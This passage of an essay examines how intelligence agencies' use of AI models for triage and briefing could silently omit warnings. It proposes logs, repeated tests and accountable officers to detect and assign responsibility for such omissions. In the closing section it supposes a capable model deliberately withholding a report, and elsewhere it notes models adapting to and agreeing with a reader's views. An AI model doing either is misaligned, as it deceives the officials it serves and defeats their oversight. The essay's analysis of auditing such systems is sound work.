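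Omissions are hard to notice because a leader delegates the task when he cannot look for himself, so he cannot check the result by looking either. An agency that gives triage to a model delegates some of the sensing a second time, and one that lets a model draft judgments does the same with some of the sense-making. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026) lists forming hypotheses, assessing confidence, surfacing dissent and building consensus among the parts of sense-making. Pfaff argues that AI cannot think, and notes that a language model, if asked, will respond that it cannot generate new knowledge. That is weak evidence, because a model's description of itself depends on the text it learned from. A better test is whether a model keeps a dissent, which researchers can measure.

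Agencies that use the same model with the same instructions will tend to discard the same reports. Human analysts at different agencies also make the same errors, because they read the same newspapers, attend the same meetings and defer to one another, as several did over Iraq's aluminum tubes. But a software update could change all of these agencies' filters at once, whereas analysts would not all change their minds overnight. Semafor reported that the CIA plans to put AI co-workers in all its analytic platforms, but it is not public how far other agencies will rely on the same suppliers.

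People leave few traces of what they reject. In 1970 a phone call could remove an item from the president's brief without any sign in the printed issue. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, published in The Cipher Brief, proposes a log of reasoning that would preserve what analysts rejected. Software can easily store every item's score, the cutoff and the instructions in force. Such a record would show that a report scored 41 when the cutoff was 50, but not necessarily why. Officials might also prefer not to keep a log that an inquiry could read.

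Dye's problem is that an agency cannot prove it has no evidence. But it could attach a record of its search, listing which collections the software searched, when, and with what question. The agency's silence would then be more informative, though the record would not show whether the software would have recognized a relevant report.

An investigator could give a model the same week's reports a hundred times, changing one thing in each batch, and count how often an order to attack reaches the summary. The same test wouldn't work on a human editor, who remembers the original decision and knows what happened next. An agency would need the right to keep a copy of the model, because otherwise the test would become impossible once the vendor retired that version.

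Testers also need the whole record of a tool's performance. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* describes a trader who can hide a run of poor returns by pretending his record began later. A vendor could do the same by starting its figures after the tool's worst misses.

**Accountability.** The Agranat Commission could question Eli Zeira five times and call for his dismissal. Nobody can punish a model, so responsibility falls on the people around it, and each of them has an excuse. The analyst approved a sound text, the manager chose a reasonable cutoff, and the company sold a product that met its specification. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, treats delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, with clearly specified roles. An intelligence agency could hand over the authority to discard reports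 far more easily than the accountability for discarding the wrong one. It could name an officer who sets each filter's cutoff and answers for what the filter loses.

Review is also the slow part of the process. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* points out that an analyst can get machine-generated correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for agencies to coordinate, sources to be validated, or approval to come through. Managers will want to shorten that wait, and some of it is waste, but it also includes the only time when another agency can object.

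A model has no job to lose, which removes one reason aides soften bad news. But the people who instruct it do have jobs, and a frightened official could tell the software to leave out "unconfirmed rumors of war". It would follow that rule more consistently than a frightened staff would. Having no fear also doesn't give a model the courage that some officials have shown. Ivan Proskurov insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and in October 1973 Mossad officials broke with the normal channels to get a warning to their chief. Software that ranks reports would do nothing like this unless somebody had built it to.

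Human briefers learn what a president likes, and an AI system might do the same by recording what he opens and which answers satisfy him. The system could adapt faster and separately for each official, leaving the secretaries of state and defense with different understandings of the situation at the border. Models also tend to agree with opinions expressed in the questions they are asked. An agency can test for these effects by having the same model write the item for an imaginary reader with the opposite views and comparing the two versions. It can also turn the adaptation off, whereas a human briefer can't choose to forget which subjects annoyed the president.

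Machines therefore have their clearest advantage in work that someone can check afterward. An agency that keeps the logs, repeats the tests and tells leaders the loss rate could know more about its omissions than any editor of the president's brief has known. An agency that buys the software only for speed would get the common errors without the benefits. Agencies have also never had enough people to read everything, and a report that nobody opened left no record either, so a careful human reader is not always the fair comparison at triage.

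### One gap, several causes

Suppose the brief describes an exercise and never mentions the order to attack. The text would be the same whatever caused the omission. The filter may have mistakenly scored the report low because similar warnings had come to nothing in past years. The system may have followed an instruction, such as a rule against single-source claims, which an official could have written to keep out rumors, protect the source or please the leader. A person may have removed the report to keep it from the leader. A capable model might also have withheld it deliberately.

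Human gatekeepers pose the same puzzle. Historians still argue about whether Filipp Golikov believed his dismissals of the German threat and whether Zeira lied about the devices. The surviving documents do not settle what either man was thinking.

With software, an investigator can separate some of the causes by experiment. If the report appears in only some runs, or returns when someone rewords it slightly, the omission was most likely an error. If it returns only when the investigator deletes a particular line of the instructions, that line caused the omission, and the investigator still has to find out who wrote it and why. If the report is missing only from versions meant for one reader, the investigator should check whether someone intended the omission, though a system that has adapted to that reader's tastes could produce the same pattern without anyone intending it. These tests are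 possible only if the agency has kept the twelve reports, the instructions and the version of the model that was running that day.
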